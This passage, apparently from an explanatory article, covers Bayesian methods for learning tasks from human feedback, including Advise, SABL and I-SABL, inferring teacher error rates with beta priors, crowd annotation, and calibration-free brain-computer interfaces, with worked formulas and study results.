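With four actions and C = 0.8, each action starts with a probability of 0.25. One "right" label raises an action's probability to 0.57, while one "wrong" label would instead lower it to 0.08. A reviewer of the paper thought it was too strong to assume a single optimal action. Griffith and colleagues replied that the assumption lets the agent learn more from each label, and that if a teacher approved of two actions, both would still become more probable than the rest, but more slowly.

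### Combining the labels with reward

Advise works alongside an ordinary reinforcement learner, which learns from rewards in its environment. Griffith and colleagues used Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a normal-gamma distribution for the long-term reward of each action in each state. The agent repeatedly draws a value for every action from these distributions, and the fraction of draws in which an action has the highest value is the probability, based on reward alone, that it is best. Advise multiplies these probabilities by the ones based on the teacher's labels and rescales the products to add up to 1.

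Suppose the shares based on reward are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the teacher says "right" once about the third action. With C = 0.8, we multiply the third share by 0.8 and the others by 0.2. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.25, 0.19, 0.5 and 0.06. This is Bayes' rule with the agent's own experience as the prior, and it is valid if the labels and the rewards are independent sources of evidence about which action is best.

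When the two sources' probabilities are multiplied, an unreliable source has little influence if its probabilities express its uncertainty correctly, although another reviewer objected that multiplication gives both sources equal weight even if one is less reliable. When C is close to 0.5, the label-based probabilities are nearly equal, so multiplying by them changes almost nothing. In practice, however, a source may be overconfident. Bayesian Q-learning, for example, settles on an action too quickly, and Griffith and colleagues had to adjust an extra exploration parameter by hand to compensate.

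### Pac-Man, Frogger and a rival method

The tests used small versions of two arcade games. In Pac-Man, the agent had to eat two food pellets on a 5 × 5 grid without meeting a ghost. In Frogger, it had to cross a 4 × 4 grid with two cars and two water hazards. The agent received 500 points for winning, −500 for losing, and −1 for each time step. A program acted as the teacher, using a person's list of the best action in every state. The experimenters set how often it responded and how often it was accurate.

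Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with both reward shaping and Action Biasing, which converts each label into a positive or negative number. The agent adds these numbers to its estimates of long-term reward when it chooses an action but doesn't count them as reward earned. The scores below are again gains over an agent without feedback.

| Simulated teacher | Game | Advise | Action Biasing |
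|---|---|---|---|
| Answers every move, always accurate | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Answers every move, always accurate | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Answers half the moves, 80% accurate | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Answers half the moves, 80% accurate | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 |

Action Biasing did better in Pac-Man when the teacher was less reliable. Griffith and colleagues attribute this partly to how strongly it follows feedback, which helped push the agent towards the goal because there were enough labels to outweigh the mistakes. Strong influence did harm when the feedback was poorer. When each label counted for 1,000 points, Action Biasing beat the agent without feedback in Pac-Man if the teacher was 80% accurate, but fell far below it at 55%. Advise scored between −0.01 and 0.21 in two harder conditions, where the teacher was either accurate only 55% of the time or silent on nine moves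 out of ten, while the lowest score among the other methods was −2.87.

The comparison favoured Advise in one respect, because Advise was given the teacher's true consistency, C, while the other methods kept settings chosen for perfect feedback. But unlike C, those settings also depend on the size of the game. In a larger Frogger game with 33,360 labelled states, Advise still sped up learning, while the other methods had almost no effect with their old settings.

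Advise did not need the exact value of C. When the true value was 0.8, an agent that assumed 0.55 learned barely faster than one without feedback, while an agent that assumed 1.0 learned faster than one with the correct value, even though the correct value should in theory make the best use of the labels. One possible reason is that the agent chose actions at random according to their probabilities, so greater confidence led to fewer bad moves. Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lead the agent to settle on a poor strategy, especially when feedback is rare.

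Labels from people later proved more useful than labels from a simulated teacher. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues asked 26 volunteers to label the moves in videos of Pac-Man games. The researchers trained agents on these labels with C set to 0.7. Over 1,000 training games on one board, agents averaged 426 points without feedback, 444 with labels from the simulated teacher and 462 with labels from people. On another board, the averages were 354, 372 and 413. The simulated teacher knew only one way to win and marked other good moves as wrong, whereas people could approve of several routes. The volunteers never taught a learning agent directly, so the experiment does not show how they would have reacted to its progress.

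### When silence is evidence

Advise ignores moves that receive no label. Cederborg and colleagues' volunteers were silent about 30% of the time, and an agent with a model of a teacher's habits can learn from those moves too. SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), which Loftin and colleagues published in 2014, treats reward, punishment and silence as the teacher's three possible responses.

In the SABL model, the teacher judges whether the action was correct and is wrong with probability ε. If the teacher judges it correct, they stay silent with probability µ+ and otherwise give a reward. If they judge it incorrect, they stay silent with probability µ− and otherwise give a punishment. Silence can follow either judgement, so its probability is the sum of two terms, one for each.

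P(silence | correct action) = (1 − ε) × µ+ + ε × µ−

P(silence | incorrect action) = ε × µ+ + (1 − ε) × µ−

For a teacher who mostly rewards, µ+ is low and µ− is high. With ε = 0.1, µ+ = 0.1 and µ− = 0.9, the model gives these probabilities.

| Response | If the action is correct | If the action is incorrect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.81 | 0.09 | 9 to 1 for "correct" |
| Punishment | 0.01 | 0.09 | 9 to 1 for "incorrect" |
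| Silence | 0.18 | 0.82 | 4.6 to 1 for "incorrect" |

Suppose this teacher says nothing after the agent's first step to the right on the grid. The probability that the goal is in column 4 or 5 falls from 40% to 13%, compared with 7% after an explicit punishment. If µ+ and µ− are equal, silence is equally likely after correct and incorrect actions, so the probability stays at 40%. If the teacher mostly punishes, with µ+ = 0.9 and µ− = 0.1, silence raises the probability to 75%. The strength of an explicit reward or punishment is (1 − ε)/ε in all three cases, because the µ terms cancel.

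Loftin and colleagues sorted teachers' behaviour in their two volunteer studies by whether the teachers responded explicitly to more than half of the correct actions and to more than half of the incorrect ones. They found 93 cases of balanced feedback, 125 focused on reward, 6 focused on punishment and 3 with little response. They described these cases as participants in the 2014 paper, but state in the 2015 journal version that they are training sessions and that one person could complete several.

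Recruitment probably explains part of the preference for reward. Many of the volunteers came from dog-training groups, where rewarding good behaviour and ignoring bad behaviour is a common method. In three studies with paid online workers, who taught an agent that looked like a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow, 446 of 519 sessions were balanced and only 59 focused on reward. Some teachers also changed strategy partway through. In the first volunteer study, about 7% of sessions went from reward-focused to balanced, so silence, which had been evidence against an action, became uninformative.

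In that first study, the Bayesian learner SABL reached fully correct behaviour in 53% of sessions, far more often than two learners that treated feedback as a number. The researchers ran SABL with µ+ = µ− = 0.1, which made silence uninformative, so SABL's use of silence cannot explain this result. The way the learners combined labels may explain part of it. Both numerical learners averaged the feedback for each action, and an average doesn't distinguish one approval from ten. One of them also counted silence as zero, so an action that had earned praise lost its high score when the teacher stopped responding. SABL used only the last label after each action, which let teachers correct a slip immediately.

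The second study gives better evidence for the value of silence, because I-SABL, a version of SABL that infers the teacher's strategy, reached a fully correct policy more often than SABL itself. In Cederborg and colleagues' experiment, agents learned faster when they treated silence as "good", even if the volunteers had been told that Pac-Man would take it to mean "bad". This does not establish what the volunteers meant by silence, because the videos showed better-than-random play, and labelling every move in them "good" also worked better than labelling every move "bad".

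The SABL parameters describe how often teachers respond, but not what they count as partial success. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues had 36 people teach a robot the same task, finding a matching set of three cards, by rating its attempts. Nine people's ratings depended on how many cards belonged to the solution, seven people's on how many rules the three cards satisfied, and the other twenty people's on both.

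### From single actions to whole tasks

An agent that learns each action separately needs feedback in every state. A list of candidate tasks removes this requirement. As on the grid, each reward function determines which actions are best and therefore what feedback to expect. Bayes' rule gives

P(task | state, action, feedback) ∝ P(task) × P(feedback | state, action, task)

A label in one cell thus changes what the agent expects to be correct everywhere else.

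Loftin and colleagues tested this in simulation on a 15 × 15 grid with 48 possible goals and two kinds of obstacle. The teacher might want the agent to avoid neither kind, either one, or both, which made 48 × 4 = 192 possible reward functions. The simulated teacher's error rate was 5%. The table shows the average number of steps before SABL ranked the correct task first, for each teacher strategy it assumed.

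| Teacher's strategy | SABL assumes the correct strategy | SABL assumes balanced feedback | SABL assumes the opposite strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rewards | 65 | 153 | failed in most runs |
| Mostly punishes | 51 | 191 | failed in most runs |

Ignoring silence more than doubled the time needed to learn, and misreading it usually prevented learning. An agent that doesn't know a teacher's strategy is therefore safer if it starts by treating silence as neutral. With a teacher who mostly punished, SABL needed only 11 explicit labels on average when it assumed the correct strategy. As the agent's behaviour improved, the teacher had less to punish, and the agent took the growing silence as evidence that it was acting correctly.

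In *Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment* (2014), MacGlashan, Littman and colleagues used the same update to teach an agent the meaning of English commands. The agent was in a simulated home with coloured rooms, chairs and bags. Its possible tasks were to go to a room or take an object to one.

The agent used a statistical translation model, which started with no knowledge of English, to turn a command such as "take the blue chair to the yellow room" into a prior over these tasks. It planned for every task with a non-zero probability and started carrying out the most probable one. After each action, it updated the probabilities using the trainer's reward, punishment or silence, and it switched plans if another task became more probable. At the end of the session, the agent retrained the translation model on the command, weighting each possible meaning by its posterior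 probability. This let it learn what words meant from the feedback, without the trainer labelling any of them.

After seven training commands, the agent interpreted all five test commands correctly, including two about objects with combinations of colour and shape it had never seen. MacGlashan and colleagues repeated the experiment with a trainer who could only punish. They set µ+ to 0.7, µ− to 0.05 and ε to 0.1, which makes silence about 5.5 times as likely after a correct action as after an incorrect one. The agent misinterpreted two of the seven training commands and received no explicit feedback on the other five. It still interpreted four of the five test commands correctly, and on the fifth it switched to the correct task after one punishment. The only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew how the system worked, so the experiment shows that the method can work but not how well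 it would work for other people.

MacGlashan and colleagues point out that planning for every task becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows. If the reward function can assign any numbers to outcomes, the agent can't list the candidates, and the denominator in Bayes' rule becomes an integral over reward functions. Baur and colleagues note that this integral is generally intractable, as is a second one that can appear in the likelihood when the teacher chooses from a large set of responses. With 25 or 192 tasks and three responses, both integrals become short sums.

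### Use since 2014

One line of work kept the model of the teacher but replaced the list of tasks. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Learning of Environment Dynamics for Sequential Tasks*, described each task by a set of adjustable numbers and used feedback and demonstrations to find the values that fitted best. They also replaced the sharp division between correct and incorrect actions with a gradual one. Let δ be the difference between an action's long-term value and the average value of the available actions. The probability of a reward is then

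P(reward) = (1 − µ+) × [(1 − 2ε) × σ(αδ) + ε]

The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises from 0 to 1, and α controls how steeply the probability rises with δ. The bracket approaches 1 − ε for an action far better than average and ε for one far worse, as in SABL. It is one half for an action of average value, so under this model the teacher answers inconsistently about actions that are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. The method produces a single best estimate of each task rather than a probability for every candidate, so it provides no measure of the agent's uncertainty.

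In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) extended Advise to several teachers whose reliability the agent has to estimate. They tested it in games and in a simulator of blood glucose control in type 1 diabetes, with simulated teachers whose accuracy ranged from 30% to 90%. For a simulated adult, feedback on randomly chosen decisions raised the share of time in the healthy glucose range during training from 60.6% to 80.4%. With a single teacher of known consistency, using the known value worked better than estimating it.

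Other researchers have applied Bayesian learning to different signals and tasks. *Bayesian learning from multi-way EEG feedback for robot navigation and target identification* uses brain signals that arise when a person notices a mistake. The aim is to spare severely disabled users the effort of controlling an assistive robot step by step. *Bayesian Test-Time Inference of Task-Aligned Similarity from Weak Interactive Feedback* (2026) keeps a joint posterior over finite sets of items the user may be looking for and criteria that may make them relevant, such as topic or style. One response often fits several combinations of item and criterion, just as one answer on the grid fits many goals.

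The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies Advise as guidance that acts on the agent's choice of actions. Simulated teachers with fixed settings are still used. In *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (2026), a simulated adviser helps agents learn control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. It gives advice half the time and is accurate either always or 90% of the time.

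## Learning the teacher's error rate and the task together

An agent that meets a new teacher doesn't know the teacher's error rate, ε, but it can estimate ε separately for each candidate task, because each task determines which answers are correct. If the goal were the top right corner, for example, the agent could mark each of the teacher's answers as accurate or mistaken and estimate ε from the counts. Under a different goal, some of those mistakes would count as accurate, so the estimate would be different. The agent can use the same counts to compare the tasks.

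### Two counts per task

Suppose k of n answers contradict a task, and the agent's prior for the teacher's error rate ε is Beta(a, b), where a is the number of imaginary mistakes and b is the number of imaginary accurate answers. For a given ε, the likelihood of the answers under that task is ε^k × (1 − ε)^(n−k). The agent averages this over its prior for ε to get the task's marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the answers under that task when ε is unknown.

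P(answers | task) = ∫ ε^k (1 − ε)^(n−k) × ε^(a−1) (1 − ε)^(b−1) / B(a, b) dε

The exponents add, as in the ordinary beta update, which leaves ε^(a+k−1) × (1 − ε)^(b+n−k−1) inside the integral. The beta function B is by definition the area under a curve of this form, so

P(answers | task) = B(a + k, b + n − k) / B(a, b)

For whole numbers, B(a, b) = (a − 1)! × (b − 1)! / (a + b − 1)!, so the agent needs only factorials. It multiplies each task's marginal likelihood by the task's prior probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. The joint posterior over tasks and error rates is then

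p(task, ε | answers) = P(task | answers) × Beta(ε; a + k, b + n − k)

This is a weighted set of beta distributions, one per task. For the 25 goals on the grid, the agent stores 25 weights and 25 values of k.

The agent can also update after every answer. It multiplies a task's weight by (a + k)/(a + b + n) if the new answer contradicts the task and by (b + n − k)/(a + b + n) if it agrees, where k and n are the counts before that answer. Under Beta(1, 4), a first contradiction multiplies the weight by 1/5, and a second one straight after it multiplies the weight by 2/6. The second lowers the weight less because, if this task is the right one, the first contradiction was a teacher error, and the agent now expects a higher error rate.

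### Three tasks and ten answers

Suppose the teacher has given ten answers, and the three candidate tasks A, B and C start out equally probable. The table gives their posterior probabilities under three assumptions about ε.

| | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that contradict the task | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| ε fixed at 0.2 | 0.941 | 0.059 | 0.0002 |
| ε ~ Beta(1, 4) | 0.855 | 0.093 | 0.052 |
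| ε ~ Beta(1, 1) | 0.452 | 0.097 | 0.452 |

Beta(1, 4) has a mean of 0.2, so the first two assumptions give the same average error rate, but they lead to different odds against a task that fits badly. If ε is fixed at 0.2, the eight mistakes in ten answers that C implies are very unlikely, and the odds of A over C are 4,096 to 1. If ε is unknown, those eight contradictions could also mean that the teacher is unreliable, and the odds are only 16.5 to 1. The posterior for the error rate is then Beta(9, 6) under C, with a mean of 0.6, and Beta(3, 12) under A, with a mean of 0.2. Averaging the means for all three tasks, weighted by the tasks' probabilities, gives an overall estimate of 0.23 for the error rate.

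### A reliable teacher or an inverted one

The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), gives A and C the same probability. Suppose A and C are opposite corners of the grid, and every move so far was correct for one and incorrect for the other. The answers fit a teacher who wants A and is wrong 20% of the time exactly as well as one who wants C and is wrong 80% of the time. Any Beta(a, b) prior with a = b treats these two teachers as equally plausible, so more answers of this kind would not break the tie.

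A prior that people are more often right than wrong breaks the tie, but it also limits how confident the agent can become. Under Beta(1, 4), the odds of A over C are 16.5 to 1 after ten answers. If the teacher continues to contradict A one time in five, the odds reach 52 to 1 after a hundred answers and approach a limit of 64 to 1, which is the prior density at 0.2 divided by the prior density at 0.8. The agent could instead rule out every error rate above one half, but the integral would then be an incomplete beta function. The agent would also become confident in the wrong corner if a person had swapped the two buttons by mistake.

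The agent can also learn about the teacher from moves on which the tasks agree, such as staying put in the centre cell, which is incorrect for both corners. The agent knows the right answer for these moves, so the teacher's answers help it estimate ε. They can change the odds between the tasks only when ε is unknown. Suppose the agent makes five moves that are incorrect under A, B and C alike, and the teacher judges four of them accurately. The counts of contradictions become 3 for A, 5 for B and 9 for C, out of 15 answers. Even with the uniform prior, the probabilities become 0.805 for A, 0.122 for B and 0.073 for C.

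### A few clean labels or many mixed ones

The same averaging corrects a weakness of Advise. Advise's formula assumes that the teacher's consistency, C = 1 − ε, is known, and depends only on how many more "right" labels than "wrong" ones an action has received. With C fixed at 0.8, the formula gives a probability of 0.985 that an action is optimal, whether it has received three "right" labels and no "wrong" ones or ten "right" and seven "wrong".

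If C instead has the prior Beta(4, 1), the marginal likelihood of r "right" and w "wrong" labels is proportional to B(4 + r, 1 + w) if the action is optimal and to B(4 + w, 1 + r) if it is not.

| "Right" and "wrong" labels | C fixed at 0.8 | C ~ Beta(4, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 0.985 | 0.952 |
| 10 and 7 | 0.985 | 0.704 |
| 52 and 48 | 0.996 | 0.557 |

If a teacher labels the same action one way ten times and the other way seven times, the teacher is probably not accurate 80% of the time, so the lead of three is weaker evidence than it would be from a teacher who is. If the labels split 52 to 48, the agent infers that the teacher is close to guessing, and the probability that the majority label is correct stays near one half.

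With this calculation, the agent learns the teacher's consistency from scratch for every action. To share what it learns across actions, it would have to consider every combination of optimal and non-optimal actions, because each combination implies a different set of correct answers. Twenty actions have over a million combinations. If the agent has a short list of candidate tasks, it only needs to consider one set of correct answers per task, and it can pool all of the teacher's answers exactly.

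### Several teachers

If several people give feedback, each can have a separate error rate with its own beta prior. When teacher j gives n_j answers, of which k_j contradict the task, the marginal likelihood is a product with one factor per teacher.

P(answers | task) = product over teachers of B(a + k_j, b + n_j − k_j) / B(a, b)

Separate rates can change the verdict. Suppose two teachers each give ten answers.

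| | First teacher | Second teacher | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that contradict A | 1 | 5 | 6 of 20 |
| Answers that contradict B | 4 | 2 | 6 of 20 |

With a single error rate for both teachers, A and B are equally probable. With separate rates and a Beta(1, 4) prior for each, A has probability 0.77. If A is the task, one teacher is very accurate and the other is close to guessing, which explains the answers better than two mediocre teachers would.

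Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, used beta priors in this way for annotators whose accuracy nobody had measured. They wanted to train a program to recognise cancer in medical images from radiologists' opinions, because the definitive test, a biopsy, is expensive and invasive. They gave each annotator two rates. Sensitivity is the probability of labelling a true positive as positive, and specificity is the probability of labelling a true negative as negative. In the log-odds that an item is positive, a positive label from an annotator counts for

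ln(sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)) + ln(specificity / (1 − specificity))

Using sensitivity and specificity as separate rates captures a teacher's habit of approving almost everything, which a single error rate misses. A teacher who says "right" to 95% of good moves and 95% of bad ones has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.05. Because this teacher is equally likely to approve good and bad moves, approval gives the learner no evidence about whether a move is good.

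With no short list of answer keys, Raykar and colleagues could not compute the posterior exactly, since a hundred images have 2^100 possible sets of true labels. They used expectation maximisation (EM), an algorithm that alternates between two estimates. It starts by setting each item's probability of being positive, q, to the share of annotators who labelled it positive. It then estimates every annotator's rates from these probabilities, recalculates the probabilities with the better annotators weighted more heavily, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. If the prior for an annotator's sensitivity is Beta(a, b), and y is 1 for each item the annotator labelled positive and 0 for the rest, the estimate is

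sensitivity = (a − 1 + Σ q × y) / (a + b − 2 + Σ q)

The method still counts cases, but the counts can be fractional, so an item with a 0.8 probability of being positive adds 0.8 of a case to the annotator's record. EM returns the most probable value, not a full distribution. Raykar and colleagues also give a beta distribution built from the fractional counts and call it a crude approximation to the posterior. EM can also settle on a local optimum.

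Raykar and colleagues simulated two expert and three novice radiologists labeling mammogram data. The experts had sensitivities of 0.90 and 0.80, and the novices between 0.55 and 0.60. By the formula above, the best expert's label counts for about ten times as much as the worst novice's. The recovered labels were scored by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen malignant case ranks above a randomly chosen benign one. Their method scored 0.991, compared with 0.962 for majority voting. With one expert and seven novices, the scores were 0.967 and 0.872. These simulated annotators followed the model exactly. With four real radiologists and 75 breast lesions, the score improved only from 0.937 to 0.944.

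Real annotators also break the assumption that they err independently and are equally accurate on every item. Raykar and colleagues note that nearly all radiologists recognise an advanced cancer, and that some are better at recognising particular kinds of lesion. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024) therefore models differences between items as well as between raters. It also advises against reducing the resulting probabilities to a single "best" label for each item.

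### When the agent doesn't know what silence means

An agent may also have to learn how a teacher tends to respond. In SABL, the strategy-aware learner from the previous section, µ+ and µ− are the probabilities that the teacher stays silent after judging an action correct or incorrect, respectively. Loftin and colleagues also built I-SABL ("inferring" SABL), which treats both as unknown, with uniform priors from 0 to 1, and keeps ε fixed.

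Rewards and punishments fit the beta update. A reward has probability (1 − ε)(1 − µ+) after a correct action and ε(1 − µ+) after an incorrect one. In both cases it multiplies the density of µ+ by 1 − µ+, which adds one to a count. A punishment does the same for µ−. Silence after a correct action, however, has the probability

(1 − ε) × µ+ + ε × µ−

The first term would add one to the count of silences for µ+, and the second would add one to the count for µ−. The agent doesn't observe whether the teacher misjudged the action, so it can't tell which term applies. One silence therefore turns a single pair of beta distributions into a mixture of two pairs, and N silences produce a mixture of up to N + 1 pairs. If ε were 0, the second term would vanish and simple counting would work again.

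The mixture alone would be manageable, but the number of possible policies is not. In the task where a dog chases rats, there are twelve situations with four possible actions each, or about 16.8 million policies. I-SABL therefore uses EM to look for the single most likely one. Starting from a random policy, it works out which teaching strategies would explain the feedback if that policy were the target. For each situation it then picks the action with the highest value of

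w × (rewards − punishments) + v × silences

Here w is ln((1 − ε)/ε), the usual weight of an explicit label. The weight of a silence, v, is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of silence after a correct action to its probability after an incorrect one, averaged over the strategies that are plausible so far. It is negative if the teacher seems to respond mainly to good actions and positive if mainly to bad ones. I-SABL repeats the two steps until the policy stops changing.

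Loftin and colleagues compared I-SABL with SABL in a study of 43 people, of whom 26 finished training at least one learner. I-SABL reached fully correct behaviour in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. The two took almost equally long to get half or three quarters of the situations right. I-SABL's advantage appeared later, as expected, because it can only infer a strategy after explicit feedback has settled some of the situations. The participants all came from dog-training forums, where reward-focused teaching is common, so they were often silent in ways that only I-SABL could use. Its advantage would be smaller with teachers who respond to everything.

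On the simulated grid with 192 possible tasks, Loftin and colleagues limited the teacher's strategy to three options: balanced, mostly rewarding and mostly punishing. That makes 576 combinations of task and strategy, few enough to update the probability of each one directly with Bayes' rule. I-SABL needed on average 44 steps to identify the task with a balanced teacher, 69 with a mostly rewarding one and 76 with a mostly punishing one. This was at most 25 steps more than SABL needed when it was told the right strategy. When SABL wrongly assumed that a mostly rewarding or mostly punishing teacher was balanced, it needed more than twice as many steps as I-SABL.

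Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, generalize this. An agent can assume one teaching strategy, average over a fixed distribution of strategies at every step, or keep updating a joint distribution over tasks and strategies. The first two are special cases of the third. The difference between the second and third explains the table of three tasks above. Only the third lets the agent learn that a particular teacher is unreliable, because the agent carries its counts forward from one answer to the next. Under Beta(1, 4), any single answer has a 0.2 probability of being a mistake, so an agent that returned to this prior at every answer would get exactly the same results as one with ε fixed at 0.2.

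In Losey and O'Malley's simulation, a person teaches a robot to sort screws by pointing at one short screw at a time. Some people point at the longest screw that still counts as short, which nearly reveals the cut-off, and others point at any short screw. In one test, 90% of the simulated people used the first strategy, but the robot's prior gave each strategy 50%. Averaging over this wrong prior worked less well than assuming everyone used the first strategy. Despite the wrong prior, the robot with the joint distribution eventually performed as well as one that knew each person's strategy.

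### How good is the demonstrator?

When a person teaches by demonstration, counting mistakes loses information, because one detour may add a single step and another may end in a trap. A common model makes the probability of each action an exponential function of its long-term value, with a parameter for how strongly the person prefers better actions. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, put a prior on that parameter in one of their two models, but they consider the exponential form "rather awkward and hard to justify".

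Their alternative is a prior on how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour, measured in expected long-term reward. The agent first uses only the observed actions to infer a distribution over the policies the demonstrator might be following, and samples policies from it. For each sampled policy and each candidate reward function, it computes how much reward the policy would lose compared with the best policy. Reward functions that make these losses small become more probable, and the prior on the shortfall determines how quickly the probability drops as the losses grow. If the list of reward functions is finite, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf can bound the number of samples the agent needs for a given accuracy.

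The exponential model has an ambiguity much like the one between reliable and inverted teachers. Doubling every reward and halving the sharpness parameter leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged, so no demonstration can distinguish the original values from the rescaled ones. To keep the reward function separate from the sharpness parameter, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf used a Dirichlet prior, which makes the rewards add up to 1.

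They also allowed each demonstration to have its own reward function, drawn from a shared distribution. This suits teachers with different preferences about the same job. In simulations with 20 tasks, this model improved as the number of demonstrations grew, while a model with one common reward function slowly got worse. A model that allows for careless teachers but not for different goals would have to treat differences in preference as mistakes.

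### Signals with no agreed meaning

So far, the agent has known which signal means "correct". Suppose instead that the teacher has two blank buttons and privately decides what they mean. The agent can still start learning, because each candidate goal determines which moves are correct. Suppose the teacher responds to eight moves. Under goal A, all four correct moves got the left button and all four incorrect moves got the right one. Under goal B, each button followed two correct and two incorrect moves. With a uniform prior on how often the teacher presses left for each meaning, the marginal likelihood is B(5, 1) × B(1, 5) = 1/25 for A and B(3, 3)² = 1/900 for B, so A is 36 times as probable. The agent has learned the goal and the meaning of the buttons together. But a goal that reverses which moves are correct under A also scores 1/25, and a prior that people are usually right no longer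 helps, because the agent doesn't know which button means "correct".

In *Simultaneous Acquisition of Task and Feedback Models*, Lopes, Cederborg and Oudeyer (2011) had a simulated robot learn which object to pick up and where to take it from a teacher whose way of giving feedback was noisy and unknown. The robot started with some of the teacher's vocabulary. According to Lopes's slides, *Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, it knew eight of the teacher's symbols and had to work out eight others. Later systems needed no known symbols. Grizou (2019) demonstrated one in *The Open Vault Challenge*, using a vault that opens to a four-digit code. The screen colours some digits yellow and others grey, and the user presses unmarked buttons to indicate the colour of the digit they have in mind. For each possible digit, the system labels every press with the colour that digit had at the time, then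 chooses the digit whose labels are most consistent.

The method is most useful for signals that nobody can label in advance. When a person sees a device make a mistake, their brain produces a characteristic electrical response that scalp electrodes can detect. The response differs between people, so a system normally needs 30 to 40 minutes of calibration before it can interpret a new user's signals. Grizou and colleagues tried to eliminate this calibration in a task where the user mentally judges each move on the 5 × 5 grid.

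Each signal is a list of 34 numbers. For every goal, the agent labels the past signals as "correct" or "incorrect" and fits a normal distribution to each group. If the goal is the true one, the groups form two fairly distinct clusters. A wrong goal mixes them. The agent doesn't know the true mean or covariance of either cluster, so it averages over both with a Jeffreys prior. The predictive distribution for a new signal is then a Student-t distribution with n − d degrees of freedom, centred on the cluster's average μ and with the scale matrix

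Σ × (n + 1) / (n × (n − d))

Here Σ is the estimated covariance, n is the number of signals and d is the number of features. This distribution has heavier tails than a normal distribution, especially when n is small, so one odd signal can't rule out a goal. In *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials*, Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues (2015) found that without this averaging the agent decided too quickly and was very sensitive to outliers such as the user's misjudgements.

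Unlike in the beta case, each goal's marginal likelihood has no simple formula if the user may misjudge moves, because every signal could belong to either cluster and the number of possible assignments doubles with each signal. If the user never errs, a formula exists, but Grizou and colleagues found that it often failed to pick out the right goal when the clusters overlapped. It compares goals only by a summary of how spread out their clusters are, and nearly all the signals get the same labels under neighbouring goals.

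The method replaces the exact calculation with a pseudo-likelihood. For each goal, the agent sets one signal aside, learns the clusters from all the others, and checks how well they predict the missing signal. It repeats this for every signal, adjusts the results for how often the resulting classifier makes mistakes, and multiplies them. An exact marginal likelihood is also a product of predictions, but it predicts each signal only from the earlier ones. The pseudo-likelihood uses every signal many times, so its scores rank the goals but are not posterior probabilities. The agent accepts a goal when, compared with each other goal in turn, its score is at least 90% of the sum of the two scores.

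Grizou and colleagues used a small T-shaped world, with the goal at one end or the other of the crossbar, to show that the agent has to move along both the crossbar and the stem. If it moves only along the crossbar, the two possible goals imply exactly opposite labels and fit the signals equally well. If it moves only along the stem, both goals imply the same labels, so the agent learns what the signals mean but nothing about the goal. On the grid, an action that is correct only at the goal, such as stopping there, helps in the same way. Iturrate and colleagues added a prior for cases where a symmetry remains. Brain signals that follow an error have higher power on average, so of two mirror-image interpretations the agent favours the one in which the "incorrect" signals have more power.

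In tests with previously recorded brain signals, the agent's first identification was correct in every run. Decoders calibrated on 200 to 400 examples got the first goal right in about three quarters of runs even with the clearest signals, though unlike the new method they could not keep learning after calibration. With artificial signals so poor that a calibrated classifier could sort them with only 50% to 60% accuracy, the agent did not reach its confidence threshold within 500 steps. This failure is fairly safe because the agent remained undecided rather than settling on a wrong goal.

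In *Calibration-Free BCI Based Control*, Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues (2014) tested a related method, which measures how much the two clusters overlap, in live experiments with four people who each did five runs. The agent found the right target in all 20 runs, after an average of 85 moves, which took a little over four minutes. Iturrate and colleagues then tested the pseudo-likelihood method live with eight people for 500 moves each, setting a new target whenever the device reached one. On average, the device reached 6.9 correct targets and 1.5 wrong ones. The first target took 165 moves and later ones about 60, because after accepting a target the agent can label all the signals it received on the way there. Some users' signals were less than 60% accurate, but the device still reached at least two correct targets for every user.

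In a simulation using the same signals, ordinary calibration took up about 200 of the 500 moves, leaving time to reach only 4.0 correct targets, but just 0.1 wrong ones. Skipping calibration gave people control sooner, but 18% of the targets they reached were wrong, compared with about 2% with calibration. That error rate might be acceptable for a cursor but not for a wheelchair. Iturrate and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by calibrating for a few minutes and then continuing to learn during use. It is also uncertain how good the signals would be outside the laboratory. Yasuhara and Nambu (2025), in *Error-related potentials during multitasking involving sensorimotor control*, point out that researchers still know little about what makes these brain responses easier or harder to detect, particularly when a person is doing something else at the same time.

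All these systems need a list of possible tasks, and some later work uses other sources of information. *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) combines unlabelled instructions with a predefined reward function and ordinary feedback. The robot learns what the instructions mean as it goes, and they then speed up its learning. *First Contact* (2022) uses neither a list of tasks nor explicit feedback. It scores an interface by mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Twelve people trained such an interface to interpret a mouse with altered controls, and in under 30 minutes they were reaching targets faster than with a random interface.

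## What a full distribution says that a single uncertainty score does not

An agent that counts approvals has a full distribution, but designers often reduce it to a single uncertainty score, such as a top probability, a variance or an entropy. They do this so that the agent can rank actions or compare its uncertainty with a threshold. Two agents with the same score can still have good reason to behave differently.

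### Same prediction, different beliefs

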